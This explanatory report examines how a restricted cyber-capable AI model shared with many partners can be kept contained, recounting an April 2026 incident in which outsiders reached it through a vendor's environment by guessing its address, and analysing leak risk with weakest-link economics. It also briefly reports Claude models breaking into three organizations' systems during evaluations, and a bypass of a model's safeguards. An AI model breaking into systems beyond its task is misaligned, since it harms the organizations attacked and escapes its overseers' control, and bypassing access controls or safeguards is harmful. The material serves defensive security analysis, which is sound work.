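# Containing access to a restricted AI model when many organizations hold it

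## How restricted AI models are shared with outside organizations

A restricted AI model is a model, sometimes a version with fewer safeguards, that only approved organizations or people may use. The company that developed the model (the provider) decides who may use it. The provider considers the model too dangerous for general release but still wants certain outsiders to work with it. Containment means ensuring that only approved users can use the model, and only for approved purposes. This is harder than guarding a model inside one company because the provider does not control the staff, contractors, laptops and passwords of each approved outside organization (partner).

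The main example is Claude Mythos, a family of models from the US company Anthropic. About 50 organizations had access in April 2026 and about 200 after an expansion in June. In October Anthropic opened the models to a wider set of applicants who pass verification.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model and shared it anyway

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, the program for sharing it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, stated that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its skill with code had made it better than all but the most expert humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old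 flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic said it limited the release because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. The company added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction, which it based instead on what the model could do in cyberattacks.

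Anthropic shared the model with outside organizations because it expected competitors to catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that reasoning, withholding the model would protect nobody once comparable ones appeared, while sharing it with the people who maintain critical software could help them fix that software in the meantime. Anthropic's partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

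The other option was a public release with filters, but in the spring Anthropic did not think the filters were good enough. In its May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Filters are hard to make precise because one that stops an attacker from probing code for weaknesses tends to stop a defender as well.

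Anthropic found a partial way around this on 9 June, when it released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer. From then on, the public could use the same model in a filtered form, so the restriction was, strictly speaking, on permission to use it with most of the cybersecurity filters off.

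### From about 50 organizations to about 200

Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. All were to use the model for defense: scanning their own code and open-source code, testing finished programs and staging mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost did not prevent most partners from using the model heavily.

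Several US banks had access to Mythos by April while the rest of the industry tried to catch up, according to Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Deutsche Bank chief executive Christian Sewing told journalists that everyone was trying to gain access, and that it was right to limit it for now.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending the program to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. The new group covered industries that had little representation before, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and included many suppliers whose code other organizations and governments rely on. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most members.

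That criterion measures how much a partner's software matters, not how carefully the partner would protect a dangerous model. Anthropic handled security separately, requiring each newcomer to meet its security requirements before gaining access. The June announcement does not list those requirements or name the newcomers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cited sources who named two more, the security and data-management firms Netskope and Rubrik. Outsiders therefore cannot identify everyone who has access or compare how well each member protects it.

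Anthropic expected access to expand beyond 200 organizations. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. In October it made Glasswing part of a three-tier program and moved the existing members into the tier with the fewest restrictions.

### Who can reach the model

The partner list leaves out several groups of people who can reach a restricted model.

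The provider's own staff get access first. After a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for widespread internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Training also produces a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which Anthropic uses in some of its risk evaluations.

A partner's users are mostly security engineers and developers. Many companies also hire outside firms to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and these contractors may work in the partner's offices and use its accounts. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm should apply for access itself instead of relying on its client's approval.

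Vendors are outside firms that work for the provider, for example on testing or training data. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms to compare model answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behavior. Adversarial testers can hardly do their work without access to a working model. Other outside firms handle the model's output. Anthropic wrote in May that it had used six independent security research firms to check flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws is worth stealing even without access to the model.

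Outside evaluators are the hardest group to set access for, because good testing requires deeper access than ordinary use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model on new data. Evaluators at any level may ask for a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, because safeguards can hide what the model is capable of. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to assist a cyberattack. Their proposed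 remedies include accounts that expire after a set time and access limited to what the evaluator's role requires. The outside testers of Mythos Preview included government organizations.

Cloud hosts are the companies whose platforms deliver the model. Partners could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own interface or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft's public catalogue lists it as *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*. All three hosts are also Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers also tested the safeguards of Fable 5 in June and found a way past some of them. One company on the partner list can therefore include several teams with different kinds of access and different managers.

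This is why "50 partners" may mean thousands of people. Anthropic gave no headcount in its April or June announcements. Its October rules allow each organization in the tier that Glasswing members joined up to 25 approved users, including all account administrators. At that limit, 50 organizations would have 1,250 users and 200 would have 5,000. The true number may be well below these maximums, but it may have been higher before October if large partners let whole departments use the model. Neither figure includes Anthropic's employees, the evaluators, the vendors or the engineers at the cloud hosts.

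### Hosted access and possession of the weights

Almost everyone in these groups has hosted access, meaning the model runs on servers that the provider or its cloud host controls. Users send requests to the server and receive only the model's answers. The provider can therefore record requests, block some of them and refuse to serve a particular account.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the model on their own hardware if they have enough computing power. Their requests do not pass through the provider's servers, so the provider cannot record or block them, or end access by closing an account. Glasswing partners use Mythos through an interface and do not receive the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that even deep evaluation need not involve handing over the weights, because evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box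 tools through an interface.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, Anthropic disputed the reasoning but said it was removing access for all users. It could do this because it hosted the models. If its partners had held copies of the weights, Anthropic could only have asked them to delete the files and hoped that they did.

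The episode also exposed a limit of hosted access, since an account does not show the provider who is using it. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Restoring access took longer than removing it. A set of US organizations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the other partners when the controls ended on 30 June.

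Another limit of revoking access is that it blocks only future requests. An unauthorized user who has already obtained a working exploit will still have it after the account is closed.

### How users prove that they may use the model

A server checks a credential, which is proof of a right of access, before answering a request. The most familiar kind is a password, and anyone who learns it can use it. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request, so software can use the model without a person signing in. Anyone with a copy of the key can usually use it too, and copies tend to end up in code, configuration files and chat messages.

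Single sign-on lets an employee use one company login for many services. When the employee leaves, the company can cut off the employee's access to all of them at once, but a thief who takes over the login may also get into all of them. A hardware security key is a small device that holds a cryptographic secret and works only with the genuine website. It makes sign-in phishing-resistant because the employee has no code to type into a fake page, and a thief who knows the password still lacks the device.

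### How access can spread beyond the approved circle

Each of the following routes leads from an approved user to an unapproved one.

- A stolen credential. An attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, or finds an API key in a file that was open to too many people. To the server, the attacker's requests arrive under an approved name.
- A willing insider. An approved user lends out a login, or runs requests for a friend or a paying outsider. A hardware key does not help here, because its rightful owner is the one using it.
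- A forgotten account. An employee changes jobs or a project ends, and nobody closes the login or deletes the key. Accounts with a built-in end date reduce this risk.
- A subcontractor. A partner or vendor passes work to another firm, and access travels with the work to people whom the provider never vetted. Vendors are a real opening: Anthropic investigated a report in April 2026 that unauthorized users had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*.
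- A product that passes the model on to customers. Anthropic permits a narrow form of this. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a partner's product runs Mythos in the background and the customer receives only a defined result, such as a suggested patch. The company argues that the greatest risk lies in direct access, where a user can steer the model toward harm. The protection lasts only as long as customers cannot get their own instructions through to the model, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt it.
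- Copied weights. An intruder or an insider copies the model itself from the provider, or from a cloud host whose machines store it. This probably takes far more skill than stealing a password, and it is the only route on which closing every account would leave the unauthorized user with a working model.

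## How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group began using the model without permission, according to a Bloomberg report published two weeks later. They got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. No published account names a Glasswing partner as the source of the access. Most of what is known about the method comes from one anonymous member of the group, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its investigation's findings.

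### From the announcement to Anthropic's response

Fortune reported the model's existence before the announcement, after a security lapse left details of it in an open database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed the leak to human error and a misconfigured content management system, the software that runs a website's pages. People who hunt for unreleased models therefore already knew this one existed.

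Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord where members look for information about unreleased AI models.

Anthropic responded the same day. Kachwala (2026), reporting for Reuters in *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through "one of our third-party vendor environments". AFP received the same statement, and its story in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, added that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help with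 model development. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length.

In its statement, the company confirmed that it was investigating and where it was looking, but not that the intrusion happened as Bloomberg described it. If the company had thought the report baseless, it would probably have said so.

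The reports from that week also do not give the date Anthropic ended the group's access. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but took this from Bloomberg, so it may describe the situation on 21 April.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, concerns Claude models that reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organizations. It is easy to confuse with an account of the April incident, in which people gained access to a model they had no permission to use, because it also involves third-party evaluation environments.

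### How good the evidence is for each link

Bloomberg cited documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* describes this person as a member of the group. The extract on Slashdot uses "the person" for both the source and the worker whose access the group used, and Futurism takes them to be the same person. If that is right, Bloomberg's source was also the insider who made the access possible. That person would know what happened but would also have reason to present it as harmless.

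The witness supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in late April, but much weaker evidence of how they first got in or what they had done with the model since then.

#### The contractor's access

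According to the Bloomberg extract, the person had permission to use Anthropic's models and the software for evaluating them, obtained through a company they did contract work for. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. This is the best supported part of the account because it fits Anthropic's reference to a vendor environment, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the outsiders gained access through a contractor's permission.

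Press accounts disagree about what the contractor did:

- The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says that the group used the contractor's credentials, and SiliconANGLE says much the same.
- Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* has the worker opening the model to colleagues.
- heise online's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos* has someone posing as an employee of a service provider.
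- Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds a connection to a vendor that does penetration testing, meaning staged attacks on a client's systems.

The accounts point to different failures. An impostor gets in when a firm checks identities badly, but a real contractor who misuses their permission passes every identity check. The Bloomberg extract supports the contractor version and doesn't mention an impostor or a penetration-testing firm.

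#### What came from Mercor

Hackers had recently stolen data from Mercor, a startup that helps several leading AI developers train their models. Tom's Hardware traces the breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models, and links it to the hacking group Lapsus$. It reports that the hackers took about four terabytes of data, that Meta paused its work with Mercor, and that lawsuits followed.

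The Mercor breach is well documented, but the evidence for its part in the Mythos incident comes from Bloomberg's source, who said the stolen data revealed the format Anthropic had used for the online locations of other models. The group also ran bots that searched for details Anthropic and others had left on unsecured sites, including GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Anthropic's statements to Reuters and AFP do not mention Mercor.

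Some coverage reduced the incident to "a Mercor leak". Kyars (2026), a blogger who set out the reported chain step by step, criticized that description as too vague. The group learned where to look from Mercor's data, but the data alone would not have let them in. Their access came from the contractor's work, and no report identifies Mercor as the company the contractor worked for.

#### The guess

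The group used the old format to make an educated guess at the new model's location. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes this as guessing its URL, or web address. This account also relies on the anonymous source.

Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it, because the server still has to accept the request. Kyars infers that the vendor's environment treated the guessed address as one the contractor was entitled to use. The contractor's permissions may have been broad enough to cover Mythos, or the server may not have checked permission for Mythos separately. Public reports do not establish which failure occurred.

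The source told Bloomberg that the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the problem was not limited to Mythos. One would expect this if the contractor's permission covered evaluation models as a class and automatically included new ones.

The reports give the least detail on how access passed from one contractor to several people in a chat channel. The others may have signed in with the contractor's login, used a connection the contractor had set up, or sent requests for the contractor to run.

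### Why this was not a partner's failure

Early comment on the incident blamed the number of partners. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He argued that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely.

The number of Glasswing partners and the way they were vetted do not explain the April access, according to the reported facts. The group came in through a firm that Anthropic had hired, using permission that the contractor held for work on Anthropic's models. This route would have stayed open if Anthropic had admitted 20 partners instead of about 50, or had made each of them pass a strict security review. It might have existed with no partners at all, since the firm's job was to help Anthropic develop and evaluate models,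 which does not depend on Glasswing. Having more partners may still raise the risk of a leak in general, and the next section covers how that risk grows with the number of holders.

Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* supports this reading, reporting that the activity appeared to involve an external development platform rather than Anthropic's production API, which customers' software normally uses to reach Anthropic's models.

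The vendor's name is not public, so the vendor or a related firm could also have been a Glasswing partner. No report suggests this, and the group used a vendor's access either way.

The incident is still evidence that one careless or disloyal holder can undo the restriction for everyone, provided that "holder" includes the firms that work for the provider. It does not support the narrower claim that the partners were the weak point. This difference matters to a provider that wants to prevent a repeat, because tougher entry requirements for partners would have taken a lot of effort without changing the vendor's environment.

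### The control that would have broken each step

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* drew ordinary security lessons from the incident: give third parties only the access that they need, monitor how they use it, keep sensitive systems isolated and avoid predictable patterns in where models are hosted. The table applies this kind of control to the reported chain, with one for each step.

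| Step in the reported chain | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's worker has broad access to evaluation systems | Permission for named models only, ending with the assignment | New models stay closed to the worker until someone at Anthropic opens them |
| The group learns Anthropic's naming format from the Mercor data and public sites | A random name for each unreleased model | Old names give no clue to new ones |
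| The group guesses the model's address | A server check of every request against a list of approved Mythos users | A correct guess meets a refusal |
| Other people in the channel use the model | Sign-in only from computers that the vendor manages | The contractor's login fails on anyone else's machine |
| The group keeps using the model | An alert when an account with no Mythos assignment sends it a request | Staff can investigate after the first request |

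The check on every request is probably the most important of these controls. It would have worked however the group found the address and whatever Mercor had lost. But it depends on the first control, because checking requests against a list of approved users achieves little if the list includes every contractor who evaluates models.

Random names are easy to set up and worth having, but they are the weakest protection in the table. A name stops protecting anything once it leaks from a configuration file or a screenshot, or a colleague passes it on. A provider that relies on outsiders not knowing an address has to keep it secret from everyone, including the contractors who use neighboring systems every day.

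Restricting sign-in to managed computers stops people from borrowing a login, but it doesn't stop a willing insider from running their requests. Only monitoring deals with that. In an analysis by The Verge, reposted as techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, the researcher Lukasz Olejnik said that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, so it should have been able to spot the group. Bloomberg's account implies that the group used the model for about two weeks before the story broke. A later section considers what that means for detection.

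Large companies use versions of all these controls. However, evaluators often need to compare several models at short notice, and a separate approval for each model slows them down. That is a reasonable argument for broad permissions across ordinary unreleased models, but a much weaker one for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

Without Anthropic's findings, nobody outside the company can say which of these controls were missing in April and which were in place but failed.

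### Simple websites and no attacks

The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage. Its members gave Mythos Preview tasks such as building simple websites and sent it no requests related to cybersecurity. No report has linked the group to an attack or suggested that it copied the model's weights.

If the group did use the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, that is good news about the group, but it isn't evidence that the controls worked. According to the source, the users chose those tasks to try to avoid detection by Anthropic. Filters and misuse monitoring largely check for dangerous content, such as a request to write an exploit. A system that examines only content can't detect that a harmless request came from an unauthorized user.

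No report describes a safeguard that would have stopped the group if it had asked the model for something worse. As far as the public record shows, the group chose not to use the model's hacking skills.

The group's own claim of harmless use is also hard to check, because a demonstration for a journalist cannot rule out harmful requests at other times. Anthropic could probably check the claim against its logs, but it has not said publicly what they contain.

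Other people may have found the same route and kept quiet about it. Futurism raised the possibility that less scrupulous users had reached Mythos without Anthropic's knowledge, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) asked readers to imagine the consequences if criminals got in next. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have broken in if a random Discord group could. Lindner offered no evidence for this, and the group already had a member with a contractor's access, which a foreign intelligence service would first have to obtain. But such services routinely recruit or impersonate contractors, and one that got in would have had no reason to reveal its access to a journalist.

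## The view that one weak partner is enough to defeat containment

Security chief David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the April leak "was bound to happen," and the argument behind his remark applies to any restricted model. The provider keeps the model contained only if every partner keeps outsiders out all year. One lapse is enough to cause a weakest-link failure, in which the least protected partner decides the outcome for the whole group. With enough partners, a leak becomes very likely even if almost all of them are careful.

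### What perfect containment would require

Perfect containment would require all of the following, every day, at every organization with access:

- The provider knows every user. Anthropic did not in June, when it had to cut off everyone to exclude foreign nationals.
- Every credential works only for its owner. This rules out passwords and ordinary API keys. Even a hardware security key protects only the sign-in. An intruder who controls the employee's laptop can wait until the employee has signed in and then send requests.
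- Nobody shares access willingly, even as a favor to a colleague.
- Access does not travel onward through contractors or products. Anthropic reported in June that Glasswing members were already working with third parties to triage the model's findings, which means sorting real and urgent flaws from the rest. These helpers need only the findings, but they could often work faster if they could question the model too.
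- No former employee still has a working login. The partner has to close every account and delete every key on the day someone leaves, including keys that the person stored in a script two years earlier.
- Someone stops every misuse before it does harm, not the next day.

Most of these conditions depend on the partner. CrowdStrike, one of the launch partners, wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview*, "Model safety is the builder's responsibility. Deployment governance is ours." CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that division. But the division is realistic, since Anthropic cannot see who has just resigned from a partner's security team or who has borrowed a colleague's laptop.

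Willing sharing may be the hardest of these to prevent because the people who do it often mean well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quoted Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, on the June order that barred foreign nationals from the newest Claude models. Gloster said that technology and security companies depend on people who are not US citizens, and that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". If half the engineers on a security team lost access, for example, they would still have the same deadline, and they would sit near colleagues with working logins. Gloster did not report any actual sharing, but the warning suggests that stricter rules about who may use a model can give people more reason to break the rule against sharing.

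### The chance of at least one leak

One well-run organization might meet all these conditions for a year. Getting every organization to meet them becomes harder as more organizations hold the model, and a short formula shows how quickly.

Let pᵢ be the chance that partner i has at least one leak in a year, where a leak means any use of the model by someone the provider has not approved. The partner then gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − pᵢ. If leaks are independent, so that one partner's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n partners get through is the product of these probabilities. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

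1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or in short form 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The figures below are illustrative because nobody has published leak rates for Glasswing partners. A later section covers measured failure rates in comparable groups.

Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of a leak each year. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. With 200 partners, it is 86.6%. The expected number of partners that leak rises from one every two years to two a year.

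Running a program for longer raises the chance of a leak, just as adding partners does. If each partner has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak passes 50% after about 17 months with 50 partners and after about four months with 200.

By the same formula, keeping the total risk below 1% a year with 200 partners would require each partner's own yearly risk to be no more than about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,900. If each partner had 25 approved users, the maximum for most Glasswing members under Anthropic's October rules, each user's yearly risk could be no more than about 1 in 500,000. Nobody could confirm from experience that a partner was this safe, because measuring a failure rate that low would take records covering tens of thousands of partner-years.

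In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The expansion would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). If each partner had a 1% chance of a leak each year, the expansion would have raised the yearly chance of at least one leak from 39.5% to 70.1%. The June expansion, which followed several weeks of work with the government and others, was larger.

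Other programs are larger. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), OpenAI planned for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams in its own program, which offers models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. If each of 2,000 holders had a 0.1% risk of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 86.5%, almost the same as for 200 holders at 1%. With 100,000 holders, fewer than Anthropic expects will eventually need such capabilities, each holder's annual risk would have to stay below about 1 in 10 million to keep the total below 1%.

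A provider could respond by giving only a few organizations access, but this would leave out the under-resourced maintainers whose code may need the most help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* also argues that a closed model may help only a few defenders, produce results that others cannot reproduce, and let one company choose who benefits.

The count of partners also understates the number of holders. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor in April, on the day Anthropic announced it, so a realistic calculation would include vendors, evaluators and cloud hosts, each with its own pᵢ. If each of 50 partners had a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak on that particular day would have been about 1 in 730, but one incident is not enough to establish whether 1% is too low.

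### Why a few weak partners account for most of the risk

Real partners differ. A global bank may have hundreds of security staff, while a nonprofit that maintains widely used software may have none. Suppose, again for illustration, that 190 of the 200 partners have a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other ten have a risk of 10%.

| Partners | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 190 at 0.1% and ten at 10% | 71.2% |
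| The same group, with the risk halved at the 190 | 68.3% |
| The same group, with the risk halved at the ten | 50.5% |
| The 190 alone, without the ten | 17.3% |

Improving security at 190 organizations enough to halve the risk at each would cut the total risk by about three percentage points. Halving the risk at each of the ten weak partners would cut the total by almost 21 points, and removing those partners from the program would cut it further.

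A provider that judged this group by its typical member would badly underestimate the risk of a leak. If all 200 partners had the typical partner's 0.1% risk, the chance of a leak would be 18.1%, about a quarter of the true 71.2%. The arithmetic average, about 0.6%, is a better guide, since 200 partners at that level would give a 69.7% chance. So the average does matter for accidental leaks, but the ten weak partners account for most of it, and the provider cannot calculate it without knowing how high their risk is.

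This also means careful partners cannot make up for careless ones. Even if the 190 careful partners never leaked, the ten careless ones would still produce a 65.1% chance of a leak each year.

### Attackers who choose their target

These calculations treat leaks as random accidents, but someone who wants the model can choose which partner to target. If the same figures are the chances that one determined attempt succeeds, an attacker who picks a partner at random succeeds about 0.6% of the time. One who can identify the weakest partners succeeds 10% of the time, about 17 times as often, and can try the next weak partner if an attempt fails. Better security at the 190 careful partners would not reduce this attacker's chance of success.

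Attackers could find weak partners by looking for past breaches, passwords for sale or neglected websites. People inside the program know more than outsiders could learn this way. Charnock and colleagues warn that letting third parties learn how a company's defenses are organized is a security risk, separate from any access they have to the model.

However, weak points often go unused. Most internet users seem to come through each year unharmed, although many protect themselves badly. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that this is because a criminal who attacks millions of people needs the attack to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth. Against such attackers, the defense depends on the combined effort of all users and not on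 the weakest one.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacking one target at a time is profitable only when the targets' value is visible and very concentrated, with a few people holding a great deal and most holding little. A restricted model fits this description well, because only a small number of organizations have access and Anthropic published the names of its launch partners. Anthropic chose not to name the June newcomers in its announcement, which makes them harder to find, and a stolen login will lose value as comparable models become available elsewhere. However, a foreign intelligence service or a curious hobbyist does not need to profit from the attack.

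### Why partners may spend too little on protection

Each partner's risk depends partly on what it spends on security. Economists have studied whether members of a group spend enough when they depend on one another for protection. Their results are more mixed than one might expect from the weakest-link argument.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared several ways individual efforts can combine to produce a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. In the standard case, the total is the sum of everyone's efforts. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when many people search for one prize. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Keeping a shared model contained is close to the weakest-link case.

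Hirshleifer found that groups fall short by considerably less under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest effort decides the result, than in the standard case, where efforts add up. In the standard case, a member can do little and let others make up the difference. Nobody can do that under the weakest-link rule, so a member who cuts back suffers the consequences directly. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. However, their players took turns, so later players could respond to what earlier ones had done, whereas Glasswing partners have no comparable view of one another's security.

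Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same idea to computer systems. In the two-member version, each member chooses an effort xᵢ that costs cᵢ per unit and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The probability P that it works depends on the smaller of the two efforts, so a member expects to gain

P(min(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Neither member gains from trying harder than the other, because the extra effort costs money and adds no reliability. The member with the lower ratio of benefit to cost stops adding effort first, and the other has no reason to go further, so the lower ratio determines how reliable the system is.

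Varian shows that identical members choose the level of effort that is best for the group, however many of them there are. When their costs differ, the group settles at the level that suits the member with the highest cost, whereas the best level depends on the average cost. Suppose P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and each of 200 members gains a value of 1 if the system works. If 199 members have a cost of 0.02 and one has a cost of 0.2, the system fails 20% of the time, compared with about 2% at the best level for the group. Larger groups tend to do worse because they are more likely to include a member for whom protection is very expensive.

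The model probably overstates how much the careful members would reduce their security. JPMorganChase has its own customers and money to protect, so it will not weaken its security just because a small software project elsewhere in Glasswing has poor controls. The model does apply to the small project, which may have little money for security and little to gain from spending more.

Uncertainty about the other members can make things worse. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link groups in which each member knows only its own costs. Even the best outcome these groups could reach was inefficient. The Glasswing partners' situation is closer to this than to one in which every member knows the others' costs.

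Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, showed how one firm's neglect can weaken another's reason to invest. Their main example is airlines that transfer bags to one another. An airline can screen the bags that its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen those that arrive from another airline. Let c be the cost of protection, L the loss from an attack, p the chance that an unprotected firm causes its own loss, and q the chance that an unprotected neighbor passes a loss on to it. A firm with no neighbors, or with a protected one, should invest if c is less than pL. If its neighbor is unprotected, it should invest only if

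c < pL(1 − q)

The limit is lower because a firm that pays for protection can still suffer a loss that began at its neighbor. In the paper's example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185. If the neighbor invests, the firm invests too, because protection costs 185 and the expected loss without it is 200. If the neighbor does not invest, protection costs the firm 185 and leaves an expected loss of 100 from the neighbor, for a total of 285. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 280, so the firm does not invest. The two firms can therefore end up with both investing or neither investing, although each is 95 better off when both invest than when neither does.

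The effect of adding firms depends on how losses spread. In the airline case, a dangerous bag reaches only one other airline, and the most a firm would pay for protection stays close to 180 however many airlines there are. In a computer network, one infected machine can compromise the others, and Kunreuther and Heal note that the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. With the same figures, a firm with 49 unprotected neighbors, each able to pass on a loss independently, would pay at most about 1.

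A leaked model is more like the computer network, because one unauthorized user can attack many organizations with it. A Glasswing partner that guards its access perfectly may still be attacked with a model that leaked elsewhere. But a partner that causes a leak may also lose its access and reputation, which gives it a reason to invest in security regardless of what the other partners do.

A larger reason for underinvestment is that much of the loss would fall on people outside the program. The calculations by Varian and by Kunreuther and Heal count only the members' own losses. Few of the millions of people who depend on a partner's code have any say in how that partner protects its logins. In Varian's model, with the same form of P and identical members, if outsiders bear nine times the members' combined loss, members who consider only their own losses would accept a failure rate ten times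 the one that is best for everyone, such as 10% instead of 1%. Even perfectly matched partners would stop investing too early under the weakest-link rule.

Legal liability could make partners take outsiders' losses into account, but the result depends on the liability rule. Varian found that making a member pay for a failure however careful it had been would not generally produce the right level of effort in a weakest-link group. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and charges only members that fell below it, could do so. Applying that rule here would require someone to define due care for holders of a restricted model and, after a failure, find out which partner had fallen short.

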